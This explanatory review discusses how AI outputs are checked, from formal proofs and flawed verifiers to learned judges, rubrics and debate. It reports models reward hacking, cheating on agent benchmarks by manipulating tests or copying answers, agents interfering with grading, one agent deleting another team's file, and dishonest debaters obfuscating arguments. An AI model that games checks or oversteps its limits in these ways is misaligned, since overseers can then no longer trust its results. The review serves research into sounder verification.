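In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

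OpenAI sent the proof to a committee of five outside experts: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In a public statement on 3 November, part of the series *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written account.

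In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem OpenAI had offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

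An existence theorem establishes that some object has a stated set of properties. If too few properties are stated, a different object may also satisfy them, just as an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only ordered output. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. It took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory to notice that the original theorem was too weak. Anyone who accepts the result must either trust their judgement that the stronger tests are enough or judge this personally.

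The committee also found that OpenAI's submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof assistant can't help with this, because its kernel checks only whether each step is valid. Douglas and colleagues treat fair attribution as part of their review and plan to recruit more experts to help with it.

Other scientists had criticised the committee for withholding the proof while it ran these checks. Douglas and colleagues reply that the problems they found are a good reason for a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the physics community should decide on such a policy, and until it does, they will not delay releases. On 25 November they published all the remaining material OpenAI had sent them, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they already knew about.

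## Checkers that make mistakes

The known errors in Lean's kernel affect only specially constructed proofs, but many of the checks developers use on AI systems give wrong results on ordinary outputs. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. A stored reference answer may itself be wrong. A learned judge, usually a language model that grades another model's output, makes mistakes like any other neural network.

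How far a user can trust an accepted output then depends on the model as well as the check. Let p be the probability that an output is right, t the probability that the check accepts a right output, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An output is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

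(1−p)f / (pt + (1−p)f).

Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and the check accepts every right output and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are right and all of them pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 99 of them pass. So 99 of the 199 accepted outputs, about half, are wrong. If the check accepted no wrong outputs, the user would need 100 outputs on average to get one that passed, but that one would always be right.

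With t at 100% and f at 1%, the result for other models is:

| Model's success rate (p) | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% |

A check that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. Adding a second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks with f at 1% together accept one in 10,000 wrong outputs, which reduces the 49.7% to 1.0%. Repeating Freivalds' check with a new random vector provides this independence, but running the same test suite twice gives the same verdicts.

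The value of f is also less stable than a soundness error, which is a bound that holds for every wrong output. A deterministic test suite always accepts or always rejects a particular wrong output, so its f is an average over the wrong outputs that one model tends to produce. That average changes if the model changes or if somebody selects among the outputs.

### Picking the output with the highest score

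A common way to use a check is to generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what this achieves when the score is only partly reliable. In their model, a candidate's true quality G and its score P both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then

G = ρ·P + √(1−ρ²)·Z,

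where Z is random noise that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the highest P tells us nothing about Z, which still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore ρ times the expected highest score.

Among 4,096 candidates, the highest score averages about 3.6. A perfect check would find a candidate of quality 3.6, but a check with a correlation of 0.5 would find one of quality 1.8. In a simulation with 20,000 trials, the weaker check achieved 50.2% of the perfect check's gain. By the same formula, the weaker check needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect check with 4, and nearly 3,000 to match a perfect check with 16.

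In this model, a check's errors are pure noise, so selecting with a poor check wastes effort but never does harm. Reddy and Karmakar also tested a check whose errors followed a pattern. The candidates were short programs built from six arithmetic operations, and a program's quality was the share of eight test inputs it got right. A learned check estimated each program's quality from the steps it contained, without running it.

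A single random program had an average quality of 0.079. Running 2,048 programs and choosing the best gave 0.831. With the learned check, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the check's scores kept rising. With so many candidates, the top-scoring programs were mostly ones that the check overrated.

This collapse doesn't always happen. Reddy and Karmakar repeated the test with about ten billion possible programs. They predicted in writing beforehand that the weak check would collapse again, but the quality of its choices only levelled off. With a stronger learned check, quality was still improving at 4,096 candidates.

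They also had a language model write Python programs, which the same model and a stronger one graded without running them. When the weaker judge chose between two programs, it achieved 83.5% of the quality that choosing by the real tests would have given, but with 32 programs it achieved only 72.9%. The stronger judge went from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Although nobody was trying to fool the judges, for 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the 32 included one that passed at most a fifth of the tests but that the weaker judge rated at least 0.8 out of 1.

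### Training on the verdicts

Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so that it produces more of whatever the check accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when the check has a fixed flaw. They use "hack" to mean a wrong output that the check accepts, and q for the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. This share is the quantity in the formula above. They assume that the check accepts every right output.

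They prove that q grows during training exactly when the sum of two terms is positive. The first, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over right outputs. The second, hack bias, is never negative and tends to grow with q, because hacks influence training more when there are more of them among the accepted outputs.

The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number for each kind of output: right, hack and rejected. Here the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so q grows only if it is already above one half. Whichever kind of accepted output is more common becomes even more common. In a neural network, the same weights affect all three kinds of output, and hacks can take over even if they start as less than half of accepted outputs. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted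 outputs were hacks at the start. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning.

The training record alone can't show whether a checker accepts wrong outputs. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, one where every output it accepts is right and another where some are wrong. It gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. No program can distinguish the two worlds from that record alone, however much data it contains. A person who knows the subject can, because they have another source of information about which outputs are right.

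Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it produced a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct outputs, 30% hacks and 40% outputs that the check rejects.

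After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The check had not changed during training. It would accept a random string of digits about 1% of the time, but f, the share of wrong answers it accepts, was 99.4% for the trained model.

The remedy was to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness. Training then made the audited hacks less likely, with an adjustment designed to keep the overall acceptance rate the same, so that the lost probability went to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Reddy and Karmakar had a similar result with a learned check. When they trained a model against a fixed version of the check, the true quality of the model's programs fell by 90% while their scores rose. Refitting the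 check to a small stream of real test results kept the quality six times as high as with the fixed version.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Other researchers found that training tolerates a faulty check quite well. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Other language models judged the answers against lists of criteria. The researchers tried judges of very different prices, then had three leading models grade the results.

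| | Moya and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Check | a rule that reads two digits | up to 12 language models as judges |
| Type of error | systematic, and only in favour of wrong answers | whatever mistakes the judges made, in both directions |
| Amount of error | accepts every wrong answer with the right last two digits | varies by judge |
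| Measure of success | exact correctness | grades from three reference models |

Plesner and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference models by its F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, scored 0.76 on the hard medical questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this judge had an average score across all three subjects within one point, on a 100-point scale, of the best result from any judge. Grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models. An even cheaper option was 2.7 points behind on average, but 6.2 points behind on the full set of medical questions.

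Training with a poor judge, whose F1 score was 0.54, left the smallest model well below its starting level. But a judge's F1 score did not reliably predict whether it would do harm. The 8-billion-parameter model also got worse when it acted as its own judge, even though its F1 score was about 0.76, close to Gemma's.

Random errors do far less damage to training than systematic ones. Suppose that a check reverses each verdict at random with probability e, and that the model is right with probability c. Its expected reward is

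(1−e)·c + e·(1−c) = e + (1−2e)·c.

If e is 20%, this is 0.2 + 0.6c. The reward is still highest when the model is always right, so training still pushes the model toward correct answers, but more weakly. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on programming problems, in which random errors of up to 20% lowered performance by about one point. Systematic errors don't average out this way. In the digit experiment, the model received the same full reward every time it copied the hint as it would have for a correct answer.

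(Random errors that hardly affect training can still ruin a filter. With p at 1%, t at 80% and f at 20%, 96% of accepted outputs are wrong.)

The difference between random and systematic errors therefore explains why the digit experiment failed so badly and the experiment with random errors didn't. It doesn't fully explain why the cheap judges worked, because a language model's mistakes aren't random. It may consistently prefer long answers, for example, and Plesner and colleagues cite other work in which trained models learned to exploit such preferences. Perhaps their own models had no easy exploit, whereas Moya and colleagues supplied one in every prompt and had already taught their model to use it.

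Some exploitation may also have gone unnoticed. The reference models may have the same biases as the cheap judges and so reward the same faults. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases. Two people reviewed 50 of one reference model's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. Neither study ran the most direct test, which would be to vary the type of error while keeping the error rate the same.

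An improved score after training is weak evidence that the check was good, because some rewards seem to help without containing any information. Plesner and colleagues mention a 2025 finding that one model got better at mathematics when its rewards were completely random. Later studies attribute this to a quirk of the training algorithm and to test problems that the model had already seen.

### Broken checks in practice

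In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) describes building 9,220 science tasks for training language models. An AI agent wrote most of each task, including a reference solution and a program to check answers. The reference solution had to pass the check.

This test misses what the team call a concordant bug, where the reference solution and the check contain the same mistake. If both use the same wrong formula, the reference solution passes and every correct answer fails. In the formula above, t is then zero, and f is 100% for anyone who makes the same mistake. These tasks look usefully difficult because no model ever solves them. Concordant bugs were the leading cause of tasks that wrongly appeared unsolvable.

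A check may be right to reject an answer even when every attempt gives that answer. In one materials science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 where they should have multiplied, and the check correctly rejected them. The team therefore added a third test, independent of the other two, that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem.

They also submitted empty, incomplete and wrong answers to every check and required all of them to fail. The most common weakness they found was outside the tasks, where the agent had enough control over the computer that would later run the check to interfere with the grading. After the team separated the agent from the grading, later audits no longer found this type of weakness. Other checks tested so few cases that a memorised list of outputs was enough to pass, and some instructions banned a method but nothing enforced the ban.

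The team also audited their largest finished model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of computer tasks. The model passed 500 of 712 attempts. Another language model read the records of those 500 and flagged 24 (4.8%) as cheating. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

If the judge was right and the tests rejected no honest solution, the model failed to solve the task properly in 236 attempts, and 24 of these passed the tests, so f is about 10%. If a weaker model had the same f but solved only 5% of tasks properly, about two thirds of its passes would come from cheating.

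The model manipulated the tests in only two of the 24 cases. In the others, it found the answer or used material that revealed it, such as a published solution. A certificate wouldn't prevent this, because a copied certificate is just as valid. This is a problem for anyone measuring a model's ability, though a user who only wants a correct answer may not mind.

### How often agents cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found such cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

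The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes some results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
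|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures aren't values of f, because they are shares of all runs and cover more than wrong outputs that passed a check. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also include cases where an agent crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates also depend on the scenarios, so a model with a rate of 0.8% here may cheat more or less often in other work. But the same scenarios produced rates from below 1% to above 60%, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

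Counting cases of cheating also requires a check, and that check can be wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case it reported in a review of agent tests, but says it may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable for the shortcuts the designers planted, but not for any they didn't think of.

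Cheating rates measured on single agents may also be too low for agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat didn't stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

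## Open-ended tasks without an agreed test of correctness

Moya and colleagues could tell that their check was faulty because they knew which digits were right. Nobody has an answer key for an essay or a business plan. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, describe the usual division of tasks into verifiable ones, where correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive answer, as in mathematics, and non-verifiable ones, where the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. But some questions have an objective answer that nobody can check. Subjectivity is only one of four reasons a certificate may be missing.

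### Why a certificate may be missing

A certificate proves that an output meets a specification. An essay has no certificate because people don't agree on what it should achieve. One teacher may want a clear argument about the causes of the First World War, and another a balanced survey. Strategic advice has the same problem if the managers who asked for it disagree about how much risk to take.

The best move in a chess position has a specification, which is that no other move leads to a better result against perfect play, but there is usually no short evidence that a move meets it. If White claims to force checkmate, the evidence is a list of White's answers to all of Black's possible replies. If Black has 30 legal moves each turn, the list has about 30 lines for mate in two, 900 for mate in three and 20 trillion for mate in ten. Most positions have no forced mate that anyone can find, and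 the claim that a move is best then concerns every possible continuation of the game.

Whether a diagnosis is correct depends on facts outside the text. A model's argument that a patient has pneumonia may be well reasoned and still be wrong, and only an X-ray or a laboratory test can show whether the patient has it. A forecast can't be checked when it is made, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

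Finally, some harm appears long after people have accepted an answer. Advice that raises a farm's yield may exhaust the soil after ten years, which a five-year trial wouldn't reveal. Unlike a weather forecast, which anyone can check on the day it covers, such advice has no date after which the farmer can rule out further damage.

### A taxonomy based on missing information

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies tasks by how far the request determines the answer. Let X be the request and Y the desired answer. The entropy H(Y) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the answer without seeing the request. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of those questions that the request settles. Majumdar calls their ratio the reliability ceiling:

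R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

No model that sees only X can resolve a larger share of the uncertainty. For example, if there are four equally likely answers, H(Y) is 2. If the request rules out two of them, one question remains open and R* is 1/2. When a company document would decide between the remaining two, giving it to the model raises the ceiling to 1. When the choice is a matter of the reader's taste, no document can do this. Majumdar therefore splits the gap 1 − R* into a resolvable part δᵣ and a subjective part δᵤ, which gives three classes of task:

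| Class | Gap | Examples | Related complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | none | arithmetic, formal proofs | P |
| Ideally verifiable | only δᵣ | factual questions, diagnosis | NP |
| Unverifiable | δᵤ above 0 | creative writing, open-ended advice | no efficient checker |

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve efficiently, and NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check efficiently. In this comparison, the missing context corresponds to the NP certificate.

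Majumdar warns that this is only an analogy, since a request can determine an answer that is too hard to compute. In chess, for example, the position determines the best move, apart from ties, so the taxonomy puts chess in the same class as arithmetic even though the best move has no short certificate. The comparison with NP is also loose, because a prover with enough computing power can always find an NP certificate from the problem itself, whereas an X-ray cannot be computed from a description of symptoms.

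Forecasts don't fit any of the classes. Next year's sales, for example, are not resolvable context, which Majumdar defines as information that already exists, or subjective context, which covers matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value.

### Several acceptable answers

According to Majumdar, a task with several acceptable answers can still be verifiable, since a checker can accept them all. The obstacle is a request that doesn't determine which answers are acceptable. The multipliers (4, −5) and (−7, 9) both give the gcd of 252 and 198, and the same checker accepts both. By contrast, a wedding toast may delight one guest and offend another. A checker that sees only the request and the toast gives one verdict, which is wrong for one of the two guests.

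The claim is right, but Majumdar's formulas don't quite express it. If people who have to write multipliers for 252 and 198 choose between these two pairs on a whim, the request leaves a question open, so R* is below 1. A whim has no fixed value, so the gap belongs to δᵤ. One of Majumdar's propositions states that no checker can be perfectly accurate when δᵤ is above zero, but the gcd checker is perfectly accurate here. The proof wrongly assumes that if the set of acceptable answers is fixed, the answer can't depend on who writes it.

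Majumdar proposes counting equivalent answers as one, for example by treating all programs that pass the same tests as a single answer. This restores R* to 1 for the gcd, but only because we already know which multipliers are valid. Someone has to write the specification to decide which answers are equivalent.

The same confusion affects Majumdar's warning that benchmark scores are unstable when R* is below 1 because a task then has several legitimate answers. The instability comes from comparing each answer with a single stored one, and a checker that tests the multipliers directly avoids it.

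A user could make the request for a wedding toast more definite by asking for one that the bride's mother will like. A toast is then acceptable if she likes it, but the only sure way to check is to ask her.

### Checking parts of an answer

Many open-ended answers contain parts that a program can check. The program can redo the calculations, confirm that a cited document exists, search that document for a quotation, and run any code. This gives a partial certificate, which guarantees only the parts the program checked.

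Suppose that a manufacturer will start selling home batteries in a region if it can expect revenue above €6 million in 2026. A language model writes a report with these points:

- Sales in the region were €40 million in 2023, €50 million in 2024 and €62.5 million in 2025, a rise of 25% each year.
- The regional energy agency writes that sales "have grown by a quarter every year since 2023".
- At this rate, sales will reach €78.1 million in 2026. A 10% share would be €7.8 million, so the company should enter the market.

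The program correctly confirms that the sales figures match their source, that the arithmetic is right, and that the quotation appears word for word in the agency's document. But in the next sentence of that document, the agency says that a subsidy ended in December 2025 and that it expects sales to halve. Sales would then be about €31 million and a 10% share €3.1 million, far below what the company needs, so the advice is wrong.

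A certificate that ruled out this kind of error would have to show that the report leaves out no important fact, which is a claim about every document that might contain one. The company could instead require the report to name any subsidy and its end date. A program could check that, but it would catch only the omissions that somebody had anticipated.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use partial checks to train models that answer questions about images. They break each task into criteria and separate the ones a program can check. For each of these, a language model copies a value, such as a time, from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. They withhold the correct value and the image from the copying model, because it might otherwise fill in a value the answer never stated. A language model judges the other criteria.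 An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, even if it meets all the others.

On 15 benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than one trained with ordinary verifiable rewards. The exact checks also gave credit to fewer wrong answers. They are still not a sound checker, because the copying model can misread an answer.

### Rubrics that a language model scores

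Yu and colleagues use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A language model usually judges all of them. A rubric for the market report might give 4 points for the size of the market, 3 for its growth rate and 3 for a clear recommendation. The misleading report would meet all three criteria and score 10 out of 10, even if the judge made no mistakes.

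Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's errors separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others, and had three leading models review the verdicts. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three reviewers rejected the judge's verdict on 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

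A strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. The three reviewers compared the original model's answers with those of the model after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

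The likely explanation is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerns faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. The reviewers are language models too, so their preferences without a rubric may also be wrong.

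Developers often have a language model write the rubric as well. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested such rubrics on questions that demand a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. The model that wrote the rubric reasoned that no trials meant a probability of zero, so one criterion gave full marks for "0.0%". An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

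Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. This answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as the honest answer on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

For comparison, Qin and colleagues prepared rubrics from lists of the claims that each set of documents does and doesn't support. None of these rubrics failed on 45 especially hard questions, on which every rubric-writing model failed at least 36% of the time. They call the lists certificates, but in the terms used here they are specifications, and people can get them wrong. An early list accepted a confident "no" to the question of whether vitamin D reduces mortality, although the evidence was insufficient to answer it. The lists were also used to decide whether an answer had broken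 the rules, so the perfect result shows that a judge can apply a good rubric, but not that the lists are right. The measured rates depend heavily on the model that makes this decision. For one set of rubrics and answers, changing only that model's configuration raised the failure rate from 33.3% to 75.6%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and training can exploit the bias. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This may reduce gaming of the listed criteria, but it can't supply a missing one, so the market report would get full marks whichever criteria were left out.

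### Training on checkable tasks and hoping for transfer

Perhaps developers could avoid judging open-ended answers if training on checkable tasks improved them as well. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with the same training method and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. In some runs, a verifier compared final answers with stored ones. In others, the reward came from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. They measured open-ended quality with Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

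| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 27.2 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 25.0 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 31.4 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 45.9 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier made almost no difference to the Llama model's open-ended quality but improved the Qwen model's a lot, though less than training on chat did. The models' starting points may explain much of this difference. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model was a base model, and about a quarter of its original answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with the verifier, only 3.2% did, so part of its gain may come from learning to finish an answer.

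Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 71.6% to 79.2%, although only 4.4% of the prompts concerned mathematics. Training with the verifier instead raised the score to 79.8%.

The Arena-Hard scores depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the advantage of training the Qwen model on chat rather than on mathematics with a verifier shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7.

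### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. For the market report, the opponent could point to the sentence about the subsidy, and the judge could confirm it in a minute. Debate can therefore expose an omission that checking the report's contents would miss, if the opponent knows about it.

For complex questions, debates can be recursive. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail even when the opponent knows the original claim is false.

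Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each with more than 300 digits, and a dishonest model claims to an opposing model that x is prime. Both models can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest model divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent can't identify it without factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If the opponent guesses, it has a one in ten chance of being right, and it must guess correctly again in every later round. Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments.

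In prover–estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. It becomes an estimator, which only states how likely each claim is. The estimator begins by giving a probability for the original claim, and each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
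2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example, the estimator runs the quick test and assigns "x is prime" a probability of 0. It then assigns each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%, because exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Since one subclaim must be false, the implied probability of the original claim is still 0, and the prover gains nothing. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't tell for any particular subclaim whether 90% is too high or too low.

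Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gains low in this way, with limited extra computing. The bound on this extra computing grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts.

An honest prover must also be able to win. This requires that the prover know the correct answers to all its subclaims and that its argument be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, where ρ is fairly small.

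For instance, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies do. If two of the eight are flawed, the majority is lost. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight is flawed with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a mathematical proof with 12 necessary steps fails if any one step is wrong. If one random step is wrong, each step is wrong with probability 1/12 and the conclusion is again certainly wrong, so ρ is 12.

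The difference grows with every round. After three rounds, training would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal in the first case and 12³ = 1,728 in the second. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the honest prover may lose. This failure is safer than accepting a false claim, and a checker that is sound but not complete fails in the same way.

The guarantee is still much weaker than a checker's. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so it can't certify a particular answer, and it assumes that the human judgements in the last round are right. An earlier preprint of the theory had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

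Experiments on debate have had mixed results. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one side and the judge asks questions. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see, but earlier studies found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. The paper itself reports that debate helps weaker judges on problems with known answers.

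*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about model judges. Judges first said which of two opposing statements they believed and how confident they were, so the researchers could see whether the arguments changed their minds. People corrected their mistakes, but weaker models didn't. This is a problem for training, which may require far more verdicts than people could give.

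### Formalise more of the world, or improve the judges?

Reddy and Karmakar want to make more questions checkable without relying on anyone's judgement. Their best argument is that a proof checker "cannot be flattered", whereas a model under enough pressure will find the weaknesses of any fixed judge. They also observe that AI has advanced fastest in fields where checks are sound and easy to run. For claims that don't fit into formal language, they propose that models state predictions with probabilities, which can be checked against later events.

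This works if honest probabilities earn the best scores. One suitable rule gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p² = (p − q)² + q·(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The market report might have to give a probability that sales in 2026 will exceed €70 million. If it said 80% and sales halved, the penalty would be 0.64. Since results can take years, a learned model would predict them in the meantime and supply the rewards for training, and developers would correct it as real results came in.

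Reddy and Karmakar concede that nobody knows how to formalise a claim such as "this drug target is promising", and that a format built for checking may exclude sound intuitions. A formal statement can also fail to express what people meant, as has happened with some Lean theorems. Events don't settle every question either. If a company stays out of the battery market, nobody will learn what it would have earned there. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. This is an exception to Reddy and Karmakar's description of reality as a reward that models can only predict and never game.

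The case for better judges is that they can grade almost any answer today, including essays and advice that can't be checked against a formal statement or a later event. A stronger judge also helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where training lowered the overall quality of medical answers by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with the weak judge, but by only 0.95 with the strong one.

Quality still fell with the strong judge, because the rubrics left out things that mattered. A model can also learn during training to exploit a judge's remaining mistakes, as happened with the flawed check in Moya and colleagues' experiment. When people want different things, as with the wedding toast, no single verdict can be right for all of them.

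Which approach is more promising depends on why the certificate is missing. Predictions suit diagnoses and forecasts, where the facts eventually become known. They don't help with an essay, which seems to need some kind of judge. Neither approach helps much with soil that fails after ten years, because the farmer will have acted on the advice long before then.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims with debate for less precise ones. For the market report, Lean would confirm that 10% of €78.1 million is about €7.8 million. The company would still depend on a debater with information about the subsidy and a judge who understood why it mattered.
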